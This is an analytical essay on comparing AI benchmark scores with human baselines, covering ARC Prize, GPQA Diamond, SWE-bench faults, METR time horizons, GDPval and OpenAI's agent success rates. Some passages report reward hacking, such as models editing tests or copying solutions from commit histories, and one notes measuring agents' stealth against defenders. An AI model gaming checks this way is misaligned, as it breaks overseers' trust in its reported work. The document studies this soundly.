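Programs also solve more tasks as a group than individually. In the first ARC competition, in 2020, the best entry solved 20 per cent of the hidden tasks, but all the entries together solved 49 per cent. A fair comparison would compare one person with one model, or a panel of people with several models. ARC Prize (2025) allows each person and each model two attempts at a task, so the individual comparison is fair in that respect. But the 100 per cent figure comes from a panel that had up to about twenty attempts at a task in total, while a model had two.

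The panel figure is still worth publishing because it shows that ordinary people can solve every puzzle without special training, so a model's failures can't be blamed on impossible puzzles. The panel may also be the right standard for some purposes. Someone who fears that AI could outwit humanity needs to compare it with people who can pool their answers, because an average person's score would set the bar too low. An employer who wants to replace one worker needs to compare the model with one worker instead.

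The same gap exists in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reports that at least two people completed each game, but in the 342 human plays it has published of the 25 public games, players completed the game only 145 times, or about 42 per cent. Only 2 of 14 players completed one of the hardest. ARC Prize has also changed its human standard for scoring. It originally compared each player's moves with those of the second-best human on a level, so one or two lucky runs could set the standard. It now uses the median player. That change and a more generous cap on the score for each level together raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

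### Experts and the word "superhuman"

GPQA Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, gives human baselines of 65 per cent for experts with PhDs and 34 per cent for skilled non-experts who could use the web. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3 per cent, so the choice of baseline no longer affects whether AI outscores humans. With 198 questions, the margin of error on Astra's score is about 2.6 points, which is much smaller than its lead over the experts but larger than its one-point lead over Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

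The human figures are less reliable than the model's. According to Vals AI, another testing company, the Diamond set consists of questions that the expert validators answered correctly and at most one of three non-experts did. On the answers used to select these questions, the experts would have scored 100 per cent and the non-experts at most 33. The quoted figures of 65 and 34 per cent must come from other answers, most likely to the larger pool from which the makers picked the Diamond set.

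When questions are selected partly because experts answered them correctly, new experts should also answer them, because an expert guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time. A question kept because of a lucky guess will look easier for experts than it is. In 2024 OpenAI recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and o1 scored higher than they did. Romero and colleagues put the average for experts in the relevant field at about 70 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that its result did not mean o1 was more capable than a person with a PhD in all respects.

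Other ways of selecting questions bias the comparison differently. ARC Prize's rule favours people, since it keeps only the tasks that people solved. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, whom the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI led, describe the opposite rule in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They left out questions that leading models could already answer, so those models were bound to do badly on the rest. A later model that failed on different questions would score higher without being better overall.

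The expert baseline on GPQA Diamond is also a composite of specialists' scores in their own fields, while Astra answered the questions in all three fields. Few biologists would do well on the physics questions. Astra missed only about seven questions in total, so it must have done well in every subject, which is a stronger result than knowing more physics than biologists do. But the baseline doesn't measure how experts would do if they could consult each other, and they would probably score well above 65 or 70 per cent.

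"Superhuman" can mean better than the average person, the average expert, the best individual, or any group of people working together. Chess programs easily meet the third standard, which is close to how Grace uses the word. Astra's score on GPQA Diamond meets the first two, but we can't tell from an expert average how the best expert would do.

This test can't show that a model meets the fourth standard, because experts wrote the answer key. If a model understood a question better than they did, its correct answer would be marked wrong. Anyone who claims that a model is superhuman should therefore name the task and the people it beat. For example, readers can check the claim that Astra outscored experts on 198 multiple-choice questions in their own fields.

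### A scale based on the world's population

Human percentages from different tests are hard to compare with each other. The ARC-AGI-2 figure describes people who came to a paid session, many of them members of the public whom ARC Prize tested in San Diego, and the GPQA figure describes people with PhDs. One remedy is to use a common unit taken from people. The research organization METR uses the time that a skilled person needs for a task. Romero and colleagues use the rarity of success in the world's population:

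$$L = -\log_B(p)$$

Here L is the level of a test item and p is the share of the world's people who would answer it correctly under similar exam conditions. The base B sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. If B is 10, an item that everyone can solve is at level 0, one that a tenth of people can solve is at level 1, and one that a hundredth can solve is at level 2.

Suppose 3 per cent of the world's people can solve an item, but 60 per cent of graduates can. Measured against the world, the item's level is −log₁₀(0.03), or 1.52. Using the graduates' success rate instead would give 0.22. A model that solves the item has done something that most graduates can do but 97 per cent of humanity can't.

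The method builds on ADeLe, a set of scales that Zhou and colleagues published in 2025 to describe what a test item demands. The scales cover 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, attention and knowledge of the natural sciences, and each has levels from 0 to 5 and above. One item may need a lot of quantitative reasoning and almost no knowledge. A language model assigns the levels by following written rules, without seeing how any model answered the item. ADeLe's rule of thumb was that each step up any scale makes success ten times rarer, and Romero and colleagues wanted to find out whether that was true.

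They collected text-only questions with known human success rates from five sources, including the PISA tests of 15-year-olds and a reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large health study. They gave language models each question, a description of the people who had taken it and their success rate, and asked what share of the world's population would get it right. They then grouped the questions by the ability each demanded most and, for each group, fitted a line to how fast the estimated difficulty rose from one level to the next. The slope of the line gave the base for that ability.

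The bases differed widely. Success became about 32 times rarer with each level of "volume", which reflects how long a task takes, and about 17 times rarer with each level of attention. The base was about 5 for knowledge and only 1.7 for quantitative reasoning. Suppose a model reaches level 4 in both knowledge and quantitative reasoning. With a base of 10, either result would put it on a par with one person in 10,000. With the new bases, the formula gives about one person in 670 for knowledge and one in nine for quantitative reasoning. (The fitted lines also start from different points, so these figures only illustrate the size of the correction.)

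Romero and colleagues conclude that, once the scales are comparable, current AI compares better with people in knowledge than in other abilities. This fits many users' impression of language models, but the evidence is thin. The tests contain far more easy questions than hard ones, so the bases are least certain at the upper levels, which matter most for strong models. For social reasoning, the line even sloped the wrong way, probably because the tests had too few questions at levels 3 and 4.

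A more serious weakness is that nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of humanity, so the method relies on a language model's estimate instead. Romero and colleagues checked the method on cases where they knew the answer. They gave five language models the success rate of one subgroup, such as younger people or the pupils of one country, and asked for the rate in the whole sample. The estimates were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points on the ICAR reasoning puzzles and 12 to 16 points on TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science.

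On TIMSS, asking a language model to correct for the sample mostly made the estimates worse. Simply using the subgroup's own rate as the estimate for everyone gave an average error of about 13 points, and only two of the five language models improved on that. The unadjusted rates also had a correlation of 0.83 with the true rates, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for the language models' estimates.

The estimates were also much less accurate for some countries than for others. Their correlation with the real results was about 0.59 in a group that included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Egypt and Indonesia. Most of the world's people live outside the English-speaking countries, so the method has to rely on the language model's estimates for the populations where they are least accurate. A logarithmic scale magnifies these errors for hard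 items. If the true share is 3 per cent and the estimate is 12 points too high, the item's level falls from 1.52 to 0.82.

One could also object that the world's population is an odd standard, since it includes babies and people with dementia, which makes "human level" easier to reach. Romero and colleagues accept this, but they compare their scale to the metre, where the exact length matters less than everyone using the same one. Once the scale is fixed, researchers can also compare a model with graduates or engineers by placing them on it. This is a reasonable defence of the choice of population, but it doesn't address the missing data.

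### Faults in the test itself

Even with the right people and matching conditions, a flawed test can make a comparison misleading. One common flaw is contamination, where the model's training data included the questions or their answers. The usual sign is a higher score on old questions than on new ones of the same difficulty. Contamination raises the model's score but not the human baseline, so it makes the model look better than it is.

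Hidden questions can leak as well. Organizers used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in four competitions, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that the organizers gave out about 10,000 scores. Each score gave a team a little information about which changes worked on those tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set by sending the tasks to the companies' systems. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) acknowledges that this carries some risk of leakage.

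Faulty marking usually lowers scores instead. If the answer key is wrong, or an automated check rejects good solutions, scores level off below 100 per cent and different models tend to fail the same items. The effect on the comparison depends on how the human score was obtained. If people took the same test with the same marking, they lose points too, but if the testers assume a human score of 100 per cent, for instance because programmers have already fixed every bug in the set, only the model loses points.

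OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the company stopped relying on the benchmark because it had faulty tests and was contaminated by training on the solutions. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, and a model passes if its repair satisfies a set of automated tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were limiting the scores. It audited the problems that models often failed, which made up 27.6 per cent of the set, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of those had tests that rejected working solutions.

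Those percentages amount to about 82 faulty problems out of 500. A programmer who failed all of them and solved the rest would score about 84 per cent, so the best models were already close to the highest score that honest work was likely to achieve. A score well above that would raise the suspicion that the model had seen the expected solutions. The audit probably missed some tests with the opposite fault, accepting bad repairs, because they would be in the problems that models usually passed, which it didn't cover. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

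OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited that one too and withdrew its endorsement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some tasks were too strict and others vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

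Faults that lower some scores and raise others can reverse a ranking. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks are broken so that no honest solution passes. One model solves 60 of the 70 sound tasks and scores 60. Another solves only 45 of them but copies 20 more solutions from the commit history, and scores 65. The second model ranks higher even though it is worse at programming, and no one could tell this from the scores alone. Someone would have to read the models' working or rerun the test without access to the history.

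Mathematics tests can have wrong answer keys too, even though their answers look easier to check. After testers correct a key, a model can score higher by giving the same correct answers that the old key marked wrong, so scores from the two versions should not be mixed. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the old and new versions of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, as separate tests. Comparisons with people should also use the same version for both, because the correction will favour the model if the human baseline comes from the faulty version and the model's score from the corrected one.

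## Scoring AI by how long tasks take people

We learn little from a percentage score once the best models solve nearly every item. METR instead measures how long each task takes a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time. This length is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and it lets METR put a model from 2019 and one from 2026 on the same chart. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls it the most famous chart in AI, and forecasts of when AI will take over long projects often start from it.

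### From task times to a curve

METR starts with about 230 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system where each fix reveals a new problem. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

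METR then pays skilled professionals, with an average of about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the n successful times, which is the nth root of their product. If three programmers repair a fault in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and twenty minutes. The geometric mean gives one very slow person less influence. If nobody has completed a task, a researcher estimates its length.

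Next comes the agent. METR chooses a harness by trying the model on a small set of practice tasks, then runs the agent six to eight times on each test task and records every run as a pass or a fail. To these results it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 100 per cent on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here p is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and β is the steepness of the curve. The formula uses the logarithm of time, so doubling the length of a task lowers the odds of success by the same factor whether the task goes from one hour to two or from ten hours to twenty.

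METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, so that 16 variations on one problem count as much as four unrelated problems. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

### A worked example

On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points are enough to reconstruct the whole curve relating the model's success rate to task length.

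At 80 per cent, 1/p − 1 is one quarter, so 27 = 289 × (1/4)^(1/β), which gives a β of about 0.585. Each doubling of a task's length lowers the logarithm of the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) by 0.585 × ln 2, or about 0.41, so the odds fall by about a third. They are even at 289 minutes and two to three at twice that length, which is a 40 per cent chance of success. The same calculation for other lengths gives this table.

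| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so the horizon doesn't cleanly separate work a model can do from work it can't. A model with a horizon of under five hours can be expected to complete more than a quarter of the 24-hour tasks and to fail more than a quarter of the one-hour tasks.

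The first row is unreliable because METR has never measured a 99 per cent horizon. The figure comes from extending a curve with only two parameters far beyond the data it was fitted to, so it doesn't show that nobody could rely on Opus 4.5 for a job longer than a few seconds. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and fitting those failures flattens the curve, which changes its predictions at every other task length.

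An experiment by METR with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, shows how strong this effect is. An analyst changed the model's record to show a pass on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the new record was strictly better, the estimated 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on short tasks, the curve could be steeper, so it crossed 50 per cent at a shorter task length. The 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

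Measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take far more data. One of the method's main developers at METR estimates that it would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with well under 1 per cent of them broken or unfair. If 2 per cent were broken, even a perfect model would score 98 per cent, and its estimated 99 per cent horizon would be zero. METR publishes only the 50 and 80 per cent figures, though it expects horizons at higher reliability to be growing at a similar rate. A hospital or bank that needs 99 per cent reliability therefore can't tell from the chart whether a model would meet that standard.

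### How people misread the figure

In a five-hour horizon, the five hours are the time a person would take to do the task. The most common mistake is to read them as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go where a person would revise it repeatedly. Running all night without achieving anything would not raise an agent's horizon.

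A 50 per cent success rate can also come from a mix of tasks the model always completes and tasks it always fails, rather than from an even chance on every task. METR examined the results of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore help with only some of the tasks it had failed. An employer who knew which tasks were in each group could get much more out of the model than they would expect from the average.

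METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a newcomer to a project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, could do in two hours. It designs the tasks to be self-contained so that they are fair to people and agents, but most professionals rely on earlier conversations and on knowing the code. Suppose a program's maintainer can fix a fault in 20 minutes, and a contractor needs two hours because he first has to learn how the program works. A model that succeeds half the time on such faults has a two-hour horizon by METR's measure, but it would save the maintainer at most 20 minutes per fault.

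The horizon also applies only to the kinds of work in the task set. When METR applied the method to other fields, it found broadly similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, partly because the models perceived images poorly. A gap of that size would reduce a 289-minute horizon to between three and seven minutes. The METR author estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

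Even within programming, the time a task takes people doesn't always predict whether models can do it. OpenAI built a test called SWE-Lancer from freelance programming jobs, each with a price. The price should roughly reflect the hours of work, but OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. The METR author says he still doesn't know why.

So an employer whose model has an eight-hour horizon can't hand over every job shorter than eight hours. Some work is worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work that gets automated. The model might need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

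### People who fail

METR's decision to discard failed human attempts affects every horizon it reports. Suppose one contractor finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after eight. METR records two hours. A statistician could argue that the failed attempt is also informative, because it shows that the task would have taken the second contractor more than eight hours. Medical researchers use this kind of partial information in survival analysis, where they include patients who are still alive when a study ends. Including the failures would raise the estimated task times, so a model that completed the same tasks would get a longer horizon.

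ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tried this with METR's data and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. A five-hour horizon would become roughly six and a half to seven and a half hours. The analysis is a blog post by a pseudonymous author who used AI to write practically all the code, but an increase is what one would expect. METR's author also says that including failures would increase the measured lengths. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

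Discarding the failed human attempts can also make AI look worse relative to people. Because the human times come only from people who succeeded, a 50 per cent success rate on eight-hour tasks does not mean that an AI does half as well as a person, though people often read it that way. If half of the contractors also failed at eight-hour tasks, Opus 4.5's predicted 43 per cent would be close to human performance. One proposal is to plot people's success rate against task length too, and compare that curve with the AI's, so that failures count on both sides.

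A person's success rate depends on how much they want to finish. Suppose METR paid contractors by the hour and let them stop whenever they liked, and half of them gave up on the eight-hour tasks. If it then offered a month's pay for each completed task, perhaps 80 per cent would finish. Their skill would be the same, but the measured human horizon would be much longer, and Opus 4.5 would no longer look like their equal. METR also asks people to work fast, which can cause mistakes that they would catch in their ordinary jobs. Similarly, ARC-AGI-3's testers earned more by abandoning hard games.

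Unlike people, an agent doesn't lose interest, although METR limits how long it can run and how much text it can produce. A human success curve would therefore partly measure how well the pay scheme kept people trying. It would still be worth publishing beside the model's curve if the testers reported what they paid for success and how long people kept trying. Without a human curve, nobody can tell from a 50 per cent horizon whether a model is more or less reliable than the professionals whose times define the scale.

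A model's measured horizon also depends on which professionals are timed. METR's author thinks that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the contractors. Timing them instead would make the tasks, and therefore the models' horizons, look shorter, whereas counting failed attempts makes them look longer.

### How uncertain the horizons are

METR calculates its margins of error by repeatedly drawing a random sample from its own tasks and results and refitting the curve. For Opus 4.5, this gave a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. The METR author said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For Opus 4.6, Lee reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours around a central estimate of 12 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein as saying that the measurement is extremely noisy.

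The intervals widen because the test has too few tasks that strong models fail. To find the length at which a model's success rate drops below half, METR needs many tasks both shorter and longer than that length, and in March 2026 it had none longer than 30 hours. Since May 2026, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

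Near the limit, choices that once hardly mattered start to affect the result. In March 2026, METR found that its software had been penalizing steep curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. The METR analyst who explained the error also tried other reasonable ways of calculating the horizons. The table below shows the effects of these alternatives, with ErnestScribbler's result in the last row.

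| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Drawing a different sample of similar tasks | often up to a factor of 2 either way |
| Fitting another reasonable curve | up to 35% lower |
| Using only unpublished tasks | usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 |
| Treating tasks over 8 hours as 8-hour tasks | 10–15% lower |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | perhaps 30% lower, with a plausible range of 0–60% |
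| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |

Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40 per cent, from about 12 hours to just over 7, when the analyst left out the tasks that anyone can read online. Almost the whole difference came from five machine-learning research problems that METR had taken from a benchmark called RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had never succeeded on one of them and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. The analyst thought the scores were probably genuine rather than a result of contamination, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimization problems elsewhere. If so, the fall shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate.

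Errors in the task lengths are harder to correct. The analyst estimated that 80 per cent of individual human times lie within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 per cent of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. METR has probably overestimated the lengths of many of the longest tasks on the list, just as some of the top scorers in an exam were probably lucky. A model that completes those tasks is credited with completing longer tasks than it did.

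A comparison between two models is somewhat more reliable than either model's figure alone, because both models attempted the same tasks and their figures share many errors. But METR's author sees little sense in asking whether a new model is 10 or 20 per cent ahead of the previous best.

### Runs in which the model cheats

Some passes come from reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the scoring rule without doing the task, for example by changing the test that is supposed to check its program. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and its staff look for others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores.

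The rule for scoring cheating can matter more than anything in the table above. METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on which rule it used.

Such large differences can arise when the curve of success against task length is flat, because a moderate difference in success rate then corresponds to a very large difference in task length. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs at eight-hour tasks, with 40 honest successes, 30 honest failures and 30 runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 57 per cent (40 of 70) if the testers discard the cheating runs. On a curve as flat as Opus 4.5's, those rates correspond to horizons of about 4, 34 and 13 hours.

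Harding and Sharadin's definition of capability seems to support excluding cheating runs. If a model was trying to fool the checker, it wasn't attempting the task, so the run doesn't show whether it would have succeeded. But a model may cheat mainly on tasks it can't do honestly. Excluding those runs would then leave out many tasks it would have failed, making it look more capable than it is. Counting them as failures avoids this, but understates the capability of a model that took a shortcut it didn't need.

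For someone who wants working software, a run in which the model cheated should count as a failure, because the program is still broken. Someone worried about whether a model can get around controls has reason to study the cheating itself, but shouldn't express the result in hours, because the human times are for people doing the actual task. The best remedy is to close the loophole and run the agent again. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and GPT-5.6 Sol's two higher figures are far above that, so no scoring rule would have made them precise. Why a model cheats is a separate question about its propensities.

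### Why the trend is firmer than the horizons

Many of these errors affect the measured horizons of old and new models alike. If METR's human times were all a third too short, every horizon would be a third too short, but the time it takes for horizons to double would not change. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, even though a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

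METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, which provided another check. METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. Its author considers the slope of the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, among the most important results of the original research and thinks it has held up well.

An error that grows with the length of the task would be more serious. For example, if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the published data. Most of the longer tasks also have no measured human times, only researchers' estimates, and a consistent mistake in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration of 2025.

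Each doubling of the time horizon may also represent a different amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

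This flat stretch doesn't explain the impression of acceleration, because the horizon grew more slowly across it than afterward. In Lee's rounded figures, the horizon was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The horizon therefore took 21 months to cross the range that Fithian found easy, doubling about every six months. It then rose from 40 minutes to Opus 4.6's 12 hours in 14 months, doubling about every three and a half. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was only 5 hours, the bottom of its interval, growth was still faster in the second period, which covered the harder range.

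Extending the trend forwards is riskier. If the horizon was 12 hours in February 2026 and doubles every six and a half months, it would reach a working month, about 167 hours, in early 2028. If it doubles every four months, it would reach that length in spring 2027. Both dates assume that the growth rate stays constant and that the 12-hour estimate is right. Some forecasters expect growth to speed up, because an AI that could do anything a person can would have no limit to its horizon. METR's author points out that changing the setting for this effect in one such forecast can move the predicted arrival of a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

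It is also unclear what a month-long horizon would mean. Most projects that take people months involve working with others, and a METR author notes that none of the tasks required repeated exchanges with a person. A model with a month-long horizon might be able to finish a month-long project alone, or only if a supervisor corrected it every morning. The tasks don't distinguish between these possibilities, and the first would be much stronger evidence that a system could pursue a plan without human help.

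### Longer tasks and tests of judgement

METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with an update on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report on abilities that could help to automate AI research, which their title also says "are getting harder to measure". The new set of tasks includes more open-ended ones and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

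The reported doubling time is about 3.6 months, down from about four on the earlier chart, which means a tenfold increase over a year instead of an eightfold one. This 10% drop is only slightly larger than the shifts ErnestScribbler produced by treating the human times differently, so it would be weak evidence that progress has sped up again. Longer tasks let METR measure stronger models, but few people will spend weeks on a test, and researchers' estimates of human time have been less accurate than timed attempts.

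The open-ended tasks address a different weakness. Companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model when its output succeeds. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in much of programming and mathematics. A computer could also mark METR's earlier tasks. METR's author points out that any such task could be used for training, so it is hard to build an automatically marked test that doesn't overestimate how well models will do on other tasks.

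Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *MIT Technology Review*, describes two tests of judgement in the update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to this account, the researchers considered none of the designs useful, though press accounts differ on how favourably they rated them. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

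These results fit the rest of the evidence, but they depend partly on the reviewers. Reviewers judge a test design's usefulness by their own needs and standards, so a score of zero would be most informative if the same reviewers accepted a good share of designs by people, without knowing who had written which. The philosophical test has a human comparison, but philosophers often disagree about the quality of an argument, so a low score may partly reflect a difference of opinion. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told *MIT Technology Review* that he welcomed the more creative evaluations and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He also thought a fuller understanding would require much more work.

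METR (2026) had found a similar division earlier in the year when it examined AI agents inside the companies that build them. It reported that agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker where the work required strategic judgement. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at only 46 per cent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks in October. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overstate what agents can do in real research.

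Harmful projects also need both kinds of skill. METR counted finding software vulnerabilities among the tasks that are easy to check, which agents did well. It found agents much weaker at stealth and at anticipating an adversary's actions. A long time horizon on software tasks is therefore better evidence that a system can find a way into a computer network than that it can stay there while competent defenders are looking for it.

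## Checking test results against real work

Suppose a law firm finds that a model catches more errors in a set of test contracts than the firm's lawyers do. The firm still doesn't know whether to hand the work over to the model. The test contracts were complete and had a known list of errors, while a real contract may arrive without its annexes, from a client who hasn't decided what he wants. METR found agents weaker at work that needs judgement than at work a computer can mark, so the firm should expect the model to do somewhat worse on real contracts.

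A trial would show how large the drop is. The firm should draw assignments at random from its real queue, because a partner who picks them by hand may pick the ones that suit the model. The lawyer who needs each review should judge it without knowing who or what wrote it, and decide whether she would send it to the client unchanged. The firm should also record the time its staff spend writing instructions and checking and repairing the model's work. Test scores leave that time out, and it can use up all the time the model saves.

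### Two tests made from paid work

OpenAI's GDPval (2025) follows the first half of this method. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals in the same occupation then judged whether a model's work was better than, as good as or worse than a human expert's, without knowing which was which. On a public subset of 220 tasks, the best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 per cent of comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83 per cent for GPT-5.4.

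The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released about a month after GDPval, tests AI agents on 240 whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design, video animation and game development. The median project took a freelancer 11.5 hours. Evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as the finished job. The best agent at launch, Manus, passed on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or about six.

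Comparing these two launch scores is fairer than comparing GPT-5.4's 83 per cent with Manus's 2.5, because the launch scores come from the same autumn and roughly the same generation of models. Even so, AI came close to matching experts on one test and failed almost everything on the other. The 2.5 per cent is also only weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which are newer.

Much of the difference comes from the kind of work being tested. GDPval's tasks mostly call for a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, which language models produce easily. Many of the freelance projects call for a video, a playable game or a 3D model, so the agent has to use specialized software and notice when the result looks wrong.

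Length matters too, because a client needs every part of a project to be good enough. Suppose a project has five parts, each as hard as a GDPval task, and a system gets each part right 47.6 per cent of the time. If the parts succeed or fail independently, it completes the whole project only 2.4 per cent of the time. The close match with Manus's score is a coincidence, but the arithmetic shows how a system with the same level of skill can score much higher on single tasks than on whole projects.

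Neither test lets the worker go back to the client with questions, which is a normal part of most jobs. GDPval's headline figure also doesn't measure how bad the losing versions were. A firm could accept a model that loses one comparison in six because its prose is dull, but not one that loses because it invents a court case.

### What OpenAI's agents finish unaided

OpenAI's researchers hand work to coding agents all day, which gives the company data on tasks that weren't designed as tests. In November 2026 OpenAI estimated how often the agents completed these tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

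The success rates vary widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent of those that involved launching one, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures for broader categories between August and October: 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

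Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the rise in the success rate is hard to interpret. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain it. The success rate could also understate the models' improvement if researchers respond to a better model by giving it harder tasks of the same length.

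The success figures in an earlier OpenAI post, from September, included tasks that agents had not completed unaided. Over the previous six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain.

### How much time a 46 per cent success rate saves

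An employer can convert a success rate into hours with a simple model. Let T be the time a person needs to do the task alone, p the agent's chance of success, i the time spent on instructions and c the time spent checking the result. If the person redoes the whole task after a failure, the expected human time is:

$$E = i + c + (1-p)\,T$$

For a three-hour task with a 46 per cent success rate and half an hour of checking, the expected human time is 0.5 + 0.54 × 3, or about 2.1 hours, a saving of 29 per cent. This leaves out, for now, the time spent on instructions. The table shows the saving at OpenAI's other success rates, assuming they would hold for a three-hour task.

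| Success rate used | Expected human time | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 23% (two-to-four-hour tasks, March) | 2.8 hours | 6% |
| 46% (two-to-four-hour tasks, October) | 2.1 hours | 29% |
| 79% (monitoring training runs) | 1.1 hours | 62% |
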